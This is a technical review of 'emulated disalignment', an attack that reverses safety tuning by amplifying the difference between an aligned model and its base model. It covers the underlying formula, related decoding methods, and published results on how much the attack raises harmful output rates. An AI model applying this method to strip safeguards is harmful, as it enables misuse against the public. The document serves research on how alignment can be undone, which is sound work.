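If the original training reached its optimum with penalty $\beta$, the formula gives the model that would result from reversing the developers' reward and training with penalty $\beta/\alpha$. An $\alpha$ of 1 keeps the original penalty, and larger values weaken it.

Stronger safety tuning can therefore make the reversed model more likely to comply, which was the intuition behind the attack. Suppose the aligned model in the example complied with probability 0.001 instead of 0.01 and refused with probability 0.979. The reversed model at $\alpha = 1$ would then comply 93 percent of the time instead of 56 percent.

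### The line through the two models

The same formula describes a whole line of models. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, index it by $\alpha$, with the aligned model at −1 and the base model at 0. Values in between mix the two, and positive values lie beyond the base model. The general method of sampling along this line is known as logit-diff amplification. For the three-token example, the line looks like this:

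| $\alpha$ | Refuse | Neutral | Comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (aligned model) | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| −0.5 | 65.6% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| 0 (base model) | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 0.04% | 43.8% | 56.1% |
| 2 | 0.0001% | 32.8% | 67.2% |

The line also extends in the other direction, past the aligned model. At $\alpha = -2$, the model would comply about three times in 100,000.

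As Reichherzer and colleagues show, the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with $\alpha$. For compliance against refusal in the example, they are

$$\log \frac{\pi_\alpha(\text{comply})}{\pi_\alpha(\text{refuse})} \approx 1.39 + 5.96\,\alpha$$

They reach zero at an $\alpha$ of about −0.23, where the model complies and refuses equally often, at 29.5 percent each. Compliance becomes more likely than refusal before the line reaches the base model.

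Temperature can't reverse the order of two tokens. Even at an infinite temperature, the aligned model would comply only a third of the time, as often as it refused. The contrast between the models changes the gap between any two tokens by a multiple of the amount that tuning changed it, so it can reverse their order.

Compliance rises steeply between the aligned model and the base model, and much more slowly after that. Each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds of complying against refusing by 388, but the base model refuses only 10 percent of the time, so any further increase has to come from reducing the probability of the neutral opening. Tuning suppressed the neutral opening almost as strongly as compliance, so each unit of $\alpha$ multiplies the odds of complying against a neutral opening by only 1.6. At large $\alpha$, the opening that tuning suppressed by the largest factor has nearly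 all the probability, however common it was in the base model.

Equal steps in $\alpha$ do not produce equal changes in behaviour. In the example, the KL divergence from the base model is 2.10 at $\alpha = -1$ but 0.13 at $\alpha = 1$. The scale also differs between pairs of models, because one unit is defined as the whole distance between the two models in a pair, however much tuning changed the model. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 may therefore be mild for one pair and extreme for another. Reichherzer and colleagues recommend using the KL divergence from the base model as a common measure.

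### What tuning can and cannot remove

The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so if the reward is finite, the optimum gives a response zero probability only if the base model already did. Ideal tuning therefore changes how likely responses are without changing the support, the set of responses with nonzero probability.

The simplest case is a reward with only two values. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this case for questions with checkable answers, where a correct response earns 1 and an incorrect one earns 0. The optimum multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so the correct responses keep the relative proportions they had in the base model. The same algebra applies to a reward that only separates safe responses from harmful ones. Harmful responses would become rarer as a group, but their relative proportions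 would be the same as in the base model.

Both the finite reward and the KL penalty are necessary for this result. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. Its target distribution multiplies the base probability of every text containing a curse by zero, which amounts to an infinitely negative reward and removes those texts from the support. They also show that without the penalty, the optimum puts all probability on the responses with the highest reward.

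For a real network, the support argument adds little, because softmax already gives every response some probability. The size of that probability matters more, and the formula allows it to be extremely small. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a refusal has a reward 2 points higher than a harmful answer, tuning lowers the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. Wu and colleagues make the same point about correct answers with probabilities so low that nobody will ever sample them. Testing can only put limits on such probabilities. If 8,192 independent samples contain no success, the probability of success could still be as high as 0.037 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But someone who has both models doesn't have to wait for a rare sample, because the formula uses the probabilities directly.

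### How far real training follows the formula

Many developers do not train as the derivation describes. Wu and colleagues note that the penalty is optional in current reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a given KL distance from its starting point. Proximal policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, also limits how far the model moves at each step. Stopping early may well produce a model close to the base, but not necessarily the one the formula gives.

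Wu and colleagues compared several reasoning models with the models their training started from, which lets us check how far real models depart from the ideal. When training rewards correct answers, the ideal optimum never makes a correct answer less likely, so the tuned model should be at least as likely as its base to solve a question in any given number of attempts. One of the tuned models was the 1.5-billion-parameter ProRL. With up to thousands of attempts per question, ProRL and its starting model solved the same 2,400 of 3,404 questions. ProRL alone solved another 36, while its starting model alone solved another 163.

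If training had raised the probability of every correct answer, chance would still produce some losses, but it should not produce more than four times as many losses as gains. On one task, a puzzle about counting legs, ProRL was right 28 percent of the time on a single attempt, and the starting model 4 percent. With 1,024 attempts per question, the starting model solved 40 percent of the questions and ProRL 30 percent. Training had made many correct answers more likely, but it had made others so unlikely that the model rarely found them even in 1,024 attempts.

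This comparison is about reasoning, not refusals, and ProRL's training periodically replaced the reference model, which the proof assumes is fixed. It is still good evidence that real training can suppress responses that the reward gave it no reason to suppress. After safety tuning, some harmful responses may therefore be much rarer than the developers' reward implies, and some harmless ones may have become rarer too. The implicit reward includes these side effects. The sampling formula still works, but it reverses the change that training actually made, which may differ from the one the developers intended.

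### How the formula developed

Researchers built most methods of this kind to improve models. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, wanted to make GPT-2 less toxic without retraining it. They trained one further model on non-toxic comments, the "expert", and another on toxic comments, the "anti-expert". At each token they added the difference between the two to GPT-2's logits:

$$z + \alpha\,(z^{+} - z^{-})$$

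On 10,000 harmless prompts, this lowered the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic from 52.0 to 12.8 percent. In a simpler version, the original model also served as the expert, which turns the expression into

$$(1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha\, z^{-}$$

This is the formula of emulated disalignment, except that the subtracted model is toxic. It cut the same chance to 19.1 percent, though the text was less fluent and less varied than with a separate expert. The formula can make text cleaner or more harmful, depending on whether the subtracted model is toxic or safe.

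The same team also showed that the contrast between a model tuned on positive film reviews and one tuned on negative reviews can steer text in either direction, depending on the sign of $\alpha$. For one set of prompts, GPT-2's continuations had all been negative, and steering made 36 percent of them positive. For another set, 99 percent had been positive, and steering toward negative sentiment reduced that to 36 percent.

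*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a large model with a small one from the same family, such as OPT with 13 billion parameters and OPT with 125 million. Small models are more prone to repetition and drifting off topic, so text that is much more probable under the large model than under the small one tends to be better. The method searches for the text with the largest difference in log-probability, which corresponds to a very large $\alpha$ in the formula above. Used alone, this difference can favour nonsense. In one example, a meaningless token had a probability of only $3 \times 10^{-9}$ under the large model, but it beat every sensible continuation because its probability under the small model was tens of thousands of times lower still. The method therefore allows only tokens at least a tenth as probable as the large model's top choice. With this limit,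 human raters preferred its text to text from top-p sampling for coherence 2.6 times as often as the reverse.

In 2023, direct preference optimisation moved the contrast into training, where it compares the model with its frozen reference to learn from human preferences. It also provided the link between log-ratios and rewards that the later methods use.

A few months later, Mitchell and colleagues applied that link to sampling. Their method, emulated fine-tuning, combines models of different sizes to find out what each stage of training contributes. To imitate a tuned Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters, they took the log-probabilities of the 70-billion base model, added those of the 7-billion chat model and subtracted those of the 7-billion base model. More pretraining mainly improved factual accuracy, and tuning at a larger scale mainly improved helpfulness. Combining a small chat model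 with a large base model also achieved nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy that a large tuned model would have brought, averaged over three model families.

In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same sum of three models as a lower-compute substitute for tuning a large model. Across tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety, it closed 88 percent of the gap between the 70-billion-parameter base model and Meta's chat version. They also tried it on GPT-3.5, a commercial model for which they could see only the five highest log-probabilities at each step. Using a small model trained on recent news articles raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about current events from 54.2 to 56.5 percent.

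The line between an aligned model and its own base appeared in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). Developers have to choose the size of the KL penalty, and testing many values normally means training many models. The paper proves that the optimal models for all these penalties lie on one line, so one aligned model and its reference are enough to approximate the rest. Its parameter $\lambda$ equals $-\alpha$, which puts the reference at 0 and the aligned model at 1. In one illustration, the researchers sent Zephyr a request for help with payment fraud. The reference model complied. At $\lambda = 1/6$ the reply expressed disapproval but still gave a general overview, at 1 it was a firm warning, and at 10 the text began to lose coherence. The researchers' stated aim was to find the best balance between alignment and fluency, and the values they tested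 above 1 strengthen alignment.

Emulated disalignment followed within weeks. Zhou and colleagues took the derivation and token-by-token sampling from emulated fine-tuning, but used a single pair of models and reversed the sign of the difference between them. They also explain the result in terms of contrastive decoding. The base model is more likely than the aligned one to produce harmful text, so the contrast amplifies that text, just as contrasting a large model with a small one amplifies the large model's strengths.

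### What else the difference contains

Besides safety, tuning usually teaches a model to follow instructions, reason in steps and write in a certain style, and the implicit reward reflects all of these. Zhou and colleagues found that, in every model family they tested, the reward tended to be higher for safe replies to harmful requests than for harmful replies. They also acknowledge that it rewards helpful answers to harmless requests. Minimising it on harmless requests should mainly make the answers less helpful.

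The proxy-tuning experiments show how large these other components can be. Liu and colleagues added the difference between the small Llama-2 chat and base models to the 13-billion-parameter base model. Toxic output on a standard test fell from 70.4 to 0.1 percent, and accuracy on arithmetic word problems rose from 6.6 to 26.4 percent. To see where the difference had its effect, they measured how much it raised the probability of each token that the combined model ranked first. In the arithmetic solutions, the average rise was 0.131 on the left-hand side of equations, where the model sets up the calculation, and 0.056 on the right-hand side, where it only gives the result. On questions that invite common misconceptions, the words that gained most included "Here", "Additionally" and "While", along with words typical of a refusal.

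Subtracting such a difference would penalise orderly reasoning and helpfulness as well as refusals. A reversed model may therefore give an incoherent or useless reply where a purely harmful model would have given a competent one, so a low rate of harm at a large $\alpha$ would not show that the base model lacked the harmful behaviour. The contrast isolates safety better when the two models differ in little else. Of Zhou and colleagues' four pairs, Alpaca and its safety-tuned version, Beaver, probably come closest to this, because Alpaca had already learned to follow instructions.

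## What the emulated disalignment experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues presented emulated disalignment in August 2024 at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their main experiments used 7-billion-parameter open models from 2023. The percentages therefore reflect an early generation of safety tuning, but the comparisons between methods still show what each part of the attack contributes.

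### The main experiment

The experiments used four pairs of models: Llama-1 and Vicuna, Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat, Mistral and Mistral-Instruct, and Alpaca and Beaver. The tuned models differ in how much safety training they had. Vicuna was trained to imitate ChatGPT, Mistral-Instruct depends on its system prompt to reinforce safety, and Beaver was trained for safety with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

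The queries came from three datasets that label each query as safe or harmful. The researchers drew 200 queries of each kind from each dataset, 1,200 in all. They sampled a reply of up to 256 tokens to each query with each of five random seeds, giving 6,000 replies per method for each model family. OpenAI-Moderation and Llama-Guard scored the replies.

Two of the four methods were baselines without any contrast: the base model with a system prompt that told it to be malicious, and the aligned model with the same kind of prompt. The base-only contrast ran the base model twice, once with the malicious instruction and once with an instruction to be helpful and harmless, and exaggerated the difference between the two. The full method kept the malicious copy of the base model but subtracted the aligned model instead. These are the average harmful rates, in percent, over all queries and both judges:

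| Family | Prompted base model | Prompted aligned model | Base-only contrast | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 2.1 | 28.0 | 37.0 |
| Mistral | 15.3 | 11.1 | 16.9 | 27.0 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 9.0 | 47.5 | 57.6 |

For the Llama-1 pair, the full method raised the rate from the base model's 19.5 percent to 32.0 percent. According to the abstract, the method doubles the harmfulness of base models. That is accurate for Alpaca, where the ratio is 2.1, but overstates the increase for the other three families, where the ratio is between 1.6 and 1.8.

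The experiments combined three datasets, two kinds of query, two judges and four model families, for a total of 48 comparisons. The full method had the highest harmful rate in 43 of them. Three of the five exceptions were in the Mistral and Alpaca families, each on harmful queries with OpenAI-Moderation as the judge. In the clearest of these, OpenAI-Moderation flagged 76.8 percent of Alpaca's replies under the base-only contrast and 60.3 percent under the full method, while Llama-Guard flagged 76.8 percent under the base-only contrast and 84.2 percent under the full method. The two judges' results show the same broad pattern but sometimes differ on which of two methods is more harmful.

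Zhou and colleagues used one amplification strength for each model family. They chose it by trial and error on fewer than 50 of their own queries and did not tune it on the evaluation datasets, so the results may understate what the method can do. The strength for Alpaca was several times higher than for the others because, they explain, Alpaca is instruction-tuned and stays coherent further from its starting point. Given this difference, Alpaca's high rate is weak evidence that its pair is inherently easier to reverse.

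### Separating the causes

Emulated disalignment doesn't require searching for a cleverly worded prompt, but in these experiments the base model in the full method still had the malicious instruction in its prompt throughout. When $\alpha$ is 0, the formula reduces to this prompted base model, which is therefore the right baseline for the attack.

The instruction also departs from the derivation, in which both models receive the same prompt. Only the base model was told to be malicious, so the difference between the two models' probabilities comes partly from tuning and partly from the prompts. The base-only contrast helps to separate these effects. It uses the same weights for both models, so it would do nothing if both had the same instruction. Whatever it adds to the prompted base model must come from exaggerating the effect of the prompts.

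That effect varies widely, adding 1.6 percentage points for Mistral, 6.7 for Llama-2 and 20.1 for Alpaca. Replacing the well-behaved copy of the base model with the aligned model then added another 10.1, 9.0 and 10.1 points. With 1,200 queries, the choice of queries can shift an average by roughly one point, so Mistral's 1.6-point gain may be chance, but the gains of 9 to 10 points are very unlikely to be. By this accounting, the aligned model supplied most of the total increase for Mistral, a little over half for Llama-2 and a third for Alpaca.

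To test whether better prompting of the base model could close the gap, the researchers gave the well-behaved copy five good examples of safe answers. The base-only contrast improved only slightly and stayed far below the full method. Safety tuning evidently changes the probabilities in ways that a few examples of good behaviour do not reproduce.

With five examples of harmful answers in its prompt, the base model alone gave harmful answers about as often as emulated disalignment did with only the instruction. Adding the same examples to emulated disalignment raised its harmful rate further. This test covered the three model families other than Alpaca. Emulated disalignment had generated the example answers, so an attacker without the aligned model would have had to find or write similar ones. Even so, adding the aligned model increased the harmful rate about as much as a better prompt can.

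### Why harmless queries drew harmful replies

By the derivation, the reversal should make replies to harmless queries less helpful, not harmful. The experiments found something else. Averaging the published rates over datasets and judges gives these percentages:

| Family and method | Safe queries | Harmful queries |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, prompted base model | 3.5 | 27.1 |
| Mistral, base-only contrast | 3.9 | 29.9 |
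| Mistral, full method | 15.8 | 38.1 |
| Alpaca, prompted base model | 12.8 | 42.0 |
| Alpaca, base-only contrast | 36.1 | 59.0 |
| Alpaca, full method | 53.0 | 62.2 |

Compared with the prompted base model, the full method raised the rate of harmful responses by less than half on harmful queries, but more than quadrupled it on safe ones. The aligned model's contribution was also larger on safe queries (17 points for Alpaca and about 11 for Llama-2) than on harmful ones (3 and about 7). Much of the headline increase therefore comes from replies to safe queries.

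Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the malicious instruction, which sometimes makes the base model open its reply to a harmless question with a few hostile words. Both models then predict the next token from the question plus that opening, which together resemble a harmful query. The aligned model gives further hostile text a very low probability, and dividing by that low probability makes such text more likely. The whole reply can then become hostile. If this explanation is right, the effect should shrink when the base model has no malicious instruction.

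The paper's printed examples are consistent with this. One question asked why turkey became the traditional food at Thanksgiving. The base model and the aligned model both answered normally despite the malicious instruction, but the full method produced a tirade against Americans. Another question, which its dataset labels as harmful, asked only for information about abandoned buildings. The base model described them, while the full method drifted into remarks about race and violent crime. Both judges flagged both of the full method's replies.

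### Harmful is not the same as useful to an attacker

The two flagged replies are offensive, but neither would help anyone commit a crime. Hateful rambling and competent instructions for something dangerous count equally toward a harmful rate. The 256-token limit also left little room for detailed instructions. The main experiment is therefore much better evidence that the method changes a model's tone and willingness than that it gives an attacker a capable assistant.

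Other attacks show that a model can become willing to answer but answer less competently. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) tested models trained to refuse harmless questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as biology and mathematics. Attacks that got past the refusals often made the answers worse. The size of that loss depends on the model. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied 28 prompt-based attacks to Anthropic's models and found that they reduced benchmark performance by an average of 33.1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort. Neither paper's figures apply to emulated disalignment, because it alters the model's next-token probabilities at every step, whereas prompt attacks leave them intact. Measuring a reversed model's competence would require tests with right and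 wrong answers.

The judges also add some uncertainty. Ratnakar and Vats (2026), in *The Geometry of Refusal*, observe that evaluators like Llama-Guard often flag replies as harmful when they begin agreeably and then refuse. Such mistakes would inflate the rates for every method compared, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Other pairs and larger models

The aligned model doesn't have to be derived from the base model it is paired with. The Llama-1, Llama-2 and Alpaca families share a vocabulary, so Zhou and colleagues could pair each base model with each aligned model, using the same strength for every pair. The table gives the harmful rates in percent.

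| Base model | On its own | Minus Vicuna | Minus Llama-2-chat | Minus Beaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 | 19.5 | 32.0 | 33.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2 | 21.3 | 41.3 | 42.2 | 31.8 |
| Alpaca | 27.4 | 42.8 | 46.2 | 47.0 |

All nine pairings of a base model with an aligned model were more harmful than the base model alone. For two of the three base models, the aligned model from the same family worked best. The exception was Llama-1, which had a slightly higher rate of harmful replies when paired with Llama-2-chat than with Vicuna. The attack worked even across families, where the models differ in pretraining as well as tuning, so the three teams' tuning must have made many of the same replies less likely.

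The common strength differed from the one used for Llama-2 and Alpaca in the main experiment, which changed their results. Llama-2 with its own aligned version reached 42.2 percent instead of 37.0, which supports the researchers' remark that their untuned strengths understate the effect. Alpaca with Beaver reached only 47.0 percent instead of 57.6.

The researchers also ran Llama-2 pairs with 13 and 70 billion parameters. At every size, the rate of harmful responses first rose and then fell as the amplification strength increased. Within this family, a tenfold increase in size did not protect against the attack.

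### Models tuned to different degrees of safety

Commercial and academic model families differ in too many ways to show whether safer tuning makes the reversal worse, so Zhou and colleagues built their own series of models. They first fine-tuned Llama-2 on a public Anthropic dataset of dialogues in which people had compared pairs of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They used both the preferred and the rejected replies, so the resulting base model learned the format of the dialogues but not which replies people preferred.

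They trained seven aligned models from this base model with direct preference optimisation. The models differed only in the KL penalty $\beta$, which was halved from each model to the next, so the most heavily tuned model had 1/64 the penalty of the most lightly tuned one. They then trained seven more models to be as harmful as possible, using the reversed preferences and the same range of penalties, which they call direct disalignment. Finally, they applied emulated disalignment to each of the seven aligned models at five strengths, which gave 35 reversed models without further training.

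A separate reward model, trained on the same human comparisons, scored the safety of replies to harmful queries. Over most of the range of safety scores, the safer an aligned model was, the more harmful its reversed version was. This trend no longer held for the safest aligned models, where direct disalignment produced far more harmful replies than emulated disalignment.

Below that point, emulated disalignment was more harmful than direct disalignment, even at an $\alpha$ of 1. This surprised the researchers, because at that strength both methods aim at the same distribution, and emulated disalignment only approximates it token by token. Direct disalignment probably also failed to reach that distribution. Its training adjusted only a small set of added weights and lasted three passes through the data, so training for longer or adjusting more weights might have closed the gap. The result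 still shows that an attacker with both models can match a moderately expensive training run without doing any training.

The reward model was trained on comparisons of helpfulness as well as harmlessness, so a rude or irrelevant reply may have scored low even if it was not dangerous. It also shared its dataset and base model with the tuned models. That makes it well suited to checking whether the formula reverses what the tuned models learned in training, but an independent judge would better measure how dangerous the reversed models were.

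### Does stronger alignment mean greater potential for harm?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that making models safer generally increases the risk of misuse under this kind of manipulation. In *The AI Alignment Paradox*, West and Aydin (2024) argue more broadly that training a model to separate good behaviour from bad more cleanly also makes it easier to switch the model from good to bad. They expect this to hold for attacks on a model's internal state, its prompt and its finished answers. Their paper is an opinion article that argues from examples, while the experiments on the series of tuned models measured one such case.

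*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) proves a theorem about prompting that suggests a similar conclusion. It treats a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and a badly behaved component. If the two are distinct enough, some prompt will bring out the bad component, however small its share. The prompt length needed grows only with the logarithm of the bad component's rarity, so reducing its share from one in a thousand to one in a million doubles the part of the length that depends on rarity. The prompt can also be shorter when the components are easier to tell apart. Safety training that makes bad behaviour both rarer and more distinct therefore has opposing effects on the length needed, and the theorem alone does not show which is larger.

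Whether safer models give more harmful reversals under emulated disalignment depends on whether the attacker can choose $\alpha$. If training reaches its optimum, the reversed model depends on $\beta$ and $\alpha$ only through their ratio, so halving $\beta$, which makes the aligned model safer, has the same effect on the reversed model as doubling $\alpha$. At a fixed $\alpha$, safer models do give more harmful reversals, as the experiment found. But an attacker who can choose $\alpha$ could get the same reversed model from a lightly tuned model as from a heavily tuned one by using a larger $\alpha$. Real training is imperfect, so heavier tuning might still give the attacker a less noisy direction to reverse.

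Reichherzer and colleagues provide some evidence on this point from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that they fine-tuned to write secure or insecure code. With more training, the failure rate levelled off at a smaller $\alpha$, which agrees with the 2024 result. But when they plotted the failure rate against the KL divergence from the base model instead of $\alpha$, the curves for six different checkpoints roughly coincided over about four orders of magnitude, so more training made little difference at a given distance from the base model. They tested only one base model and one coding prompt, so hateful or dangerous replies may behave differently.

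The main experiment of 2024 doesn't show a simple relation between safety and reversal either. It used the same amplification strength for Llama-2 and Mistral. Llama-2-chat was far safer than Mistral-Instruct under the malicious instruction, with harmful rates of 2.1 and 11.1 percent, yet subtracting Llama-2-chat added slightly less to the base-only contrast than subtracting Mistral-Instruct. This is weak evidence because the base models also differed, but a strong effect of safer tuning should have been visible.

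Tuning may also isolate the difference between good and bad less cleanly than the broader paradox assumes. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for such a difference by comparing the weights of base models with those of their aligned versions. The directions in which tuning had changed the weights most were not specific to safety. Further training along them strongly affected both useful and harmful behaviour.

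How much danger the aligned model adds also depends on what the attacker could do without it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes alignment techniques that fail to prevent misuse from those that facilitate it. Most attacks on aligned models show only a failure to prevent misuse. Emulated disalignment is evidence of facilitation, since the aligned model made the result more harmful than the base model alone could. But the attack requires the base model, and as Reichherzer and colleagues note, anyone able to run the contrast already has the less safe of the two models. The added danger is therefore the difference between what an attacker can get out of the base model and what the contrast produces. In 2024 that difference was 9 to 10 points in harmful rate over the base-only contrast, and five well-chosen examples gave the base model a gain of similar size. Alignment can backfire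 in this limited sense. The stronger claim, that each improvement in safety training raises the potential for harm, holds at a fixed $\alpha$ over part of the range, and the theory gives no reason to expect it once the attacker can adjust $\alpha$.

### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the full 2024 experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, but researchers still treat the method as a reference point. *JULI* (2025) proposes a different attack, lists this one among the established methods, and compares the access that each needs. *Jailbreaking LLMs via Calibration* (2026) works with a related three-model attack, which uses a small unaligned model and its aligned version to undo the tuning of a large model. The paper treats this task as estimating the large model's distribution before alignment.

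Of the methods tested on newer models, Ratnakar and Vats's is the most similar to the base-only contrast. They exaggerated the difference between a single tuned model's outputs under permissive and restrictive system prompts. Combined with an additional intervention, this greatly increased compliance in models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The method doesn't use a base model, so it doesn't test what the difference between a base and an aligned model contributes.

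Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, used the difference between a base model and its aligned version to make the aligned model safer. At each step they lowered the scores of tokens that were more likely under the base model of Llama 3.1 8B than under the aligned version, in proportion to the gap. This cut the success rate of an attack that writes the first four tokens of the model's reply from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, and changed scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning by about one point or less. The difference between the two versions therefore still carried a strong safety signal in a model from 2024, but the experiment did not measure how harmful the model would become if the adjustment were reversed.

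Work on the harmful direction in newer models has mostly been for measurement. The Qwen3-8B study is one example. In another, *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mixed Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant to estimate how often the original model shows rare harmful behaviour.

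## Where the contrast stops working

The formula for emulated disalignment is exact for whole responses, but software has to apply it one token at a time. It also divides by the aligned model's probabilities, which can be extremely small. For both reasons, the reversed model can behave quite differently from the one in the derivation, and the errors tend to grow with α.

### What the token-by-token rule leaves out

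Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is either A or B. Both models give A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and after A they give the same probabilities for the second token. After B, the base model gives a safe and a harmful second token 0.5 each, while the aligned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1.

At α = 1, the formula squares the base probability and divides by the aligned one. For the first token this gives 0.5 for both A and B, so B keeps 50 percent. Applied to whole responses, the formula gives a different result:

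| Response | Base | Aligned | Weight | Exact share | Token-by-token share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, any continuation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 26% | 50% |
| B, then safe | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 7% | 5% |
| B, then harmful | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 66% | 45% |

B now gets about 74 percent. The two rules differ only in how often a response begins with B. When one does, both rules choose the harmful continuation nine times out of ten.

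The exact weight of a first token is its token-by-token weight multiplied by

$$F = \sum_{\text{continuations}} \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}^{\,1+\alpha}}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}^{\,\alpha}}$$

where the probabilities are those of everything that follows the token. For positive α, $F$ is 1 if the models agree on all later text and above 1 if they differ. It is 1 after A and 2.78 after B. The token-by-token rule ignores $F$, so it chooses too rarely the openings that lead to the largest disagreements. These gaps can compound. If the models differed in the same way at each of ten tokens after B, $F$ would be about 27,000. The exact rule would then almost always begin with B, and the token-by-token rule would still do so half the time.

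The same gap exists for a single model. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that raising the probability of whole responses to a power is not the same as sampling at a low temperature, although people often assume it is. To weight each possible next token, the exact method raises the probability of every complete continuation to the power and then adds the results, while low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the total. The exact method therefore gives more weight to openings with a few very likely continuations, and low-temperature sampling gives more to openings with many unlikely ones. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the condition for the two to agree. At each step, low-temperature sampling divides by a number that makes the probabilities sum to one, and the product of these numbers must be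 the same for every response. In the two-token case, the product is 1 for responses that begin with A and 2.78 for those that begin with B.

### How much the gap matters in practice

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured the gap on a small task. They gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and multiplied the resulting probabilities to find names that suit both. They scored 200 completions in two ways, once by multiplying token by token and once by multiplying the probabilities of whole completions. As a check, they compared both sets of scores with GPT-2's probabilities after a prompt that asked for a physicist and author. The whole-completion scores correlated with those probabilities at 0.958, and the token-by-token scores at 0.090. The token-by-token method overrated "a great guy",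 because its first words are plausible after either prompt, and underrated "Carl Sagan".

This experiment multiplies probabilities, whereas emulated disalignment divides them, and it uses an old model and very short texts. It shows that the gap can be large, but it doesn't measure the gap for a reversed chat model.

Chan and colleagues correct the error with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates many responses in parallel and gives each a weight. It periodically copies responses with high weights and drops those with low ones. In the two-token case, about 500 of 1,000 responses sampled token by token would begin with B. Each of these has a weight of 2.78, and the others have a weight of 1, so resampling would raise the number beginning with B to about 735, which matches the exact rule. *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2025) found that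 token-by-token products without such weights were significantly worse approximations of the intended distribution in every domain it tested.

However, the correction takes a lot of compute for long responses. According to *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026), samplers of this kind, given a realistic amount of compute, fail to reproduce even the single-model distribution that Karan and Du describe. The harmful rates that Zhou and colleagues published are therefore for the token-by-token approximation, for which they cite only a loose bound on the error. An exact sampler might produce more harm, as in the two-token case, but it might just as well produce more nonsense, because $F$ also grows when the models disagree about nonsense.

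### How a meaningless token can win

Add a fourth token to the three-token example, a fragment that makes no sense as the start of a reply. The base model gives it a probability of 0.00001 and the aligned model $10^{-12}$. Neither model would produce it in ordinary use. At α = 1 its weight is

$$\frac{(10^{-5})^2}{10^{-12}} = 100$$

Compliance has a weight of 16, the neutral opening 12.5 and refusal 0.01. The meaningless token therefore takes about 78 percent of the distribution.

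| α | Refuse | Neutral | Comply | Meaningless token | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 40% | 0.001% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.6% | 49.1% | 49.7% | 0.6% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.008% | 9.7% | 12.5% | 77.8% | 8.5 |
| 2 | almost 0 | 0.00003% | 0.00006% | over 99.999% | 11.5 |

The problem arises because training barely constrains such small probabilities. Whether a token has a probability of $10^{-8}$ or $10^{-12}$ makes almost no difference to the text a model writes or to its score in training. The ratio between two such probabilities is therefore largely noise, and this ratio is raised to the power α. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are also many chances for an extreme ratio at every step.

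The limit that Li and colleagues added to contrastive decoding, known as the plausibility cut-off, guards against such tokens. It keeps a token only if

$$\pi_{\text{base}}(\text{token}) \ge c \cdot \max_{w}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(w)$$

where $w$ runs over the vocabulary and $c$ is a fraction, 0.1 in their experiments. In the example, the base model's top token has a probability of 0.5, so the limit is 0.05. The cut-off removes the meaningless token and keeps the other three, and compliance at α = 1 returns to 56 percent.

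The cut-off depends on the model's confidence. When one token has nearly all the probability, it may be the only one left, and the contrast then has no effect. This solves a second problem in contrastive decoding, which arises when the next token is obvious. After the first part of "unicorn", both models Li and colleagues compared gave the second part a probability of about 0.99. The difference between them was close to zero, so bad continuations scored higher. Emulated disalignment is less prone to this error because its formula includes the base model's probability as well as the contrast.

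Without the cut-off, contrastive decoding's score fell from 0.92 to 0.01 on a 0-to-1 scale of how closely machine text resembles human text. Contrastive decoding corresponds to a very large α, so removing the cut-off should do less damage at moderate values of α.

The cut-off can also exclude the behaviour an auditor is looking for. Suppose a base model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.05. Compliance then falls below the limit of 0.09, so the cut-off excludes it at every α, however strongly tuning suppressed it. This could easily happen with base models whose training data already include assistant-style text, and with failures that are rare even before tuning.

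### Why harm rises and then falls

In the table above, compliance rises from 40 to about 50 percent and then falls sharply. The rates of harmful replies in the 2024 experiments followed the same pattern, and the two judges agreed on it even though they sometimes disagreed about individual replies.

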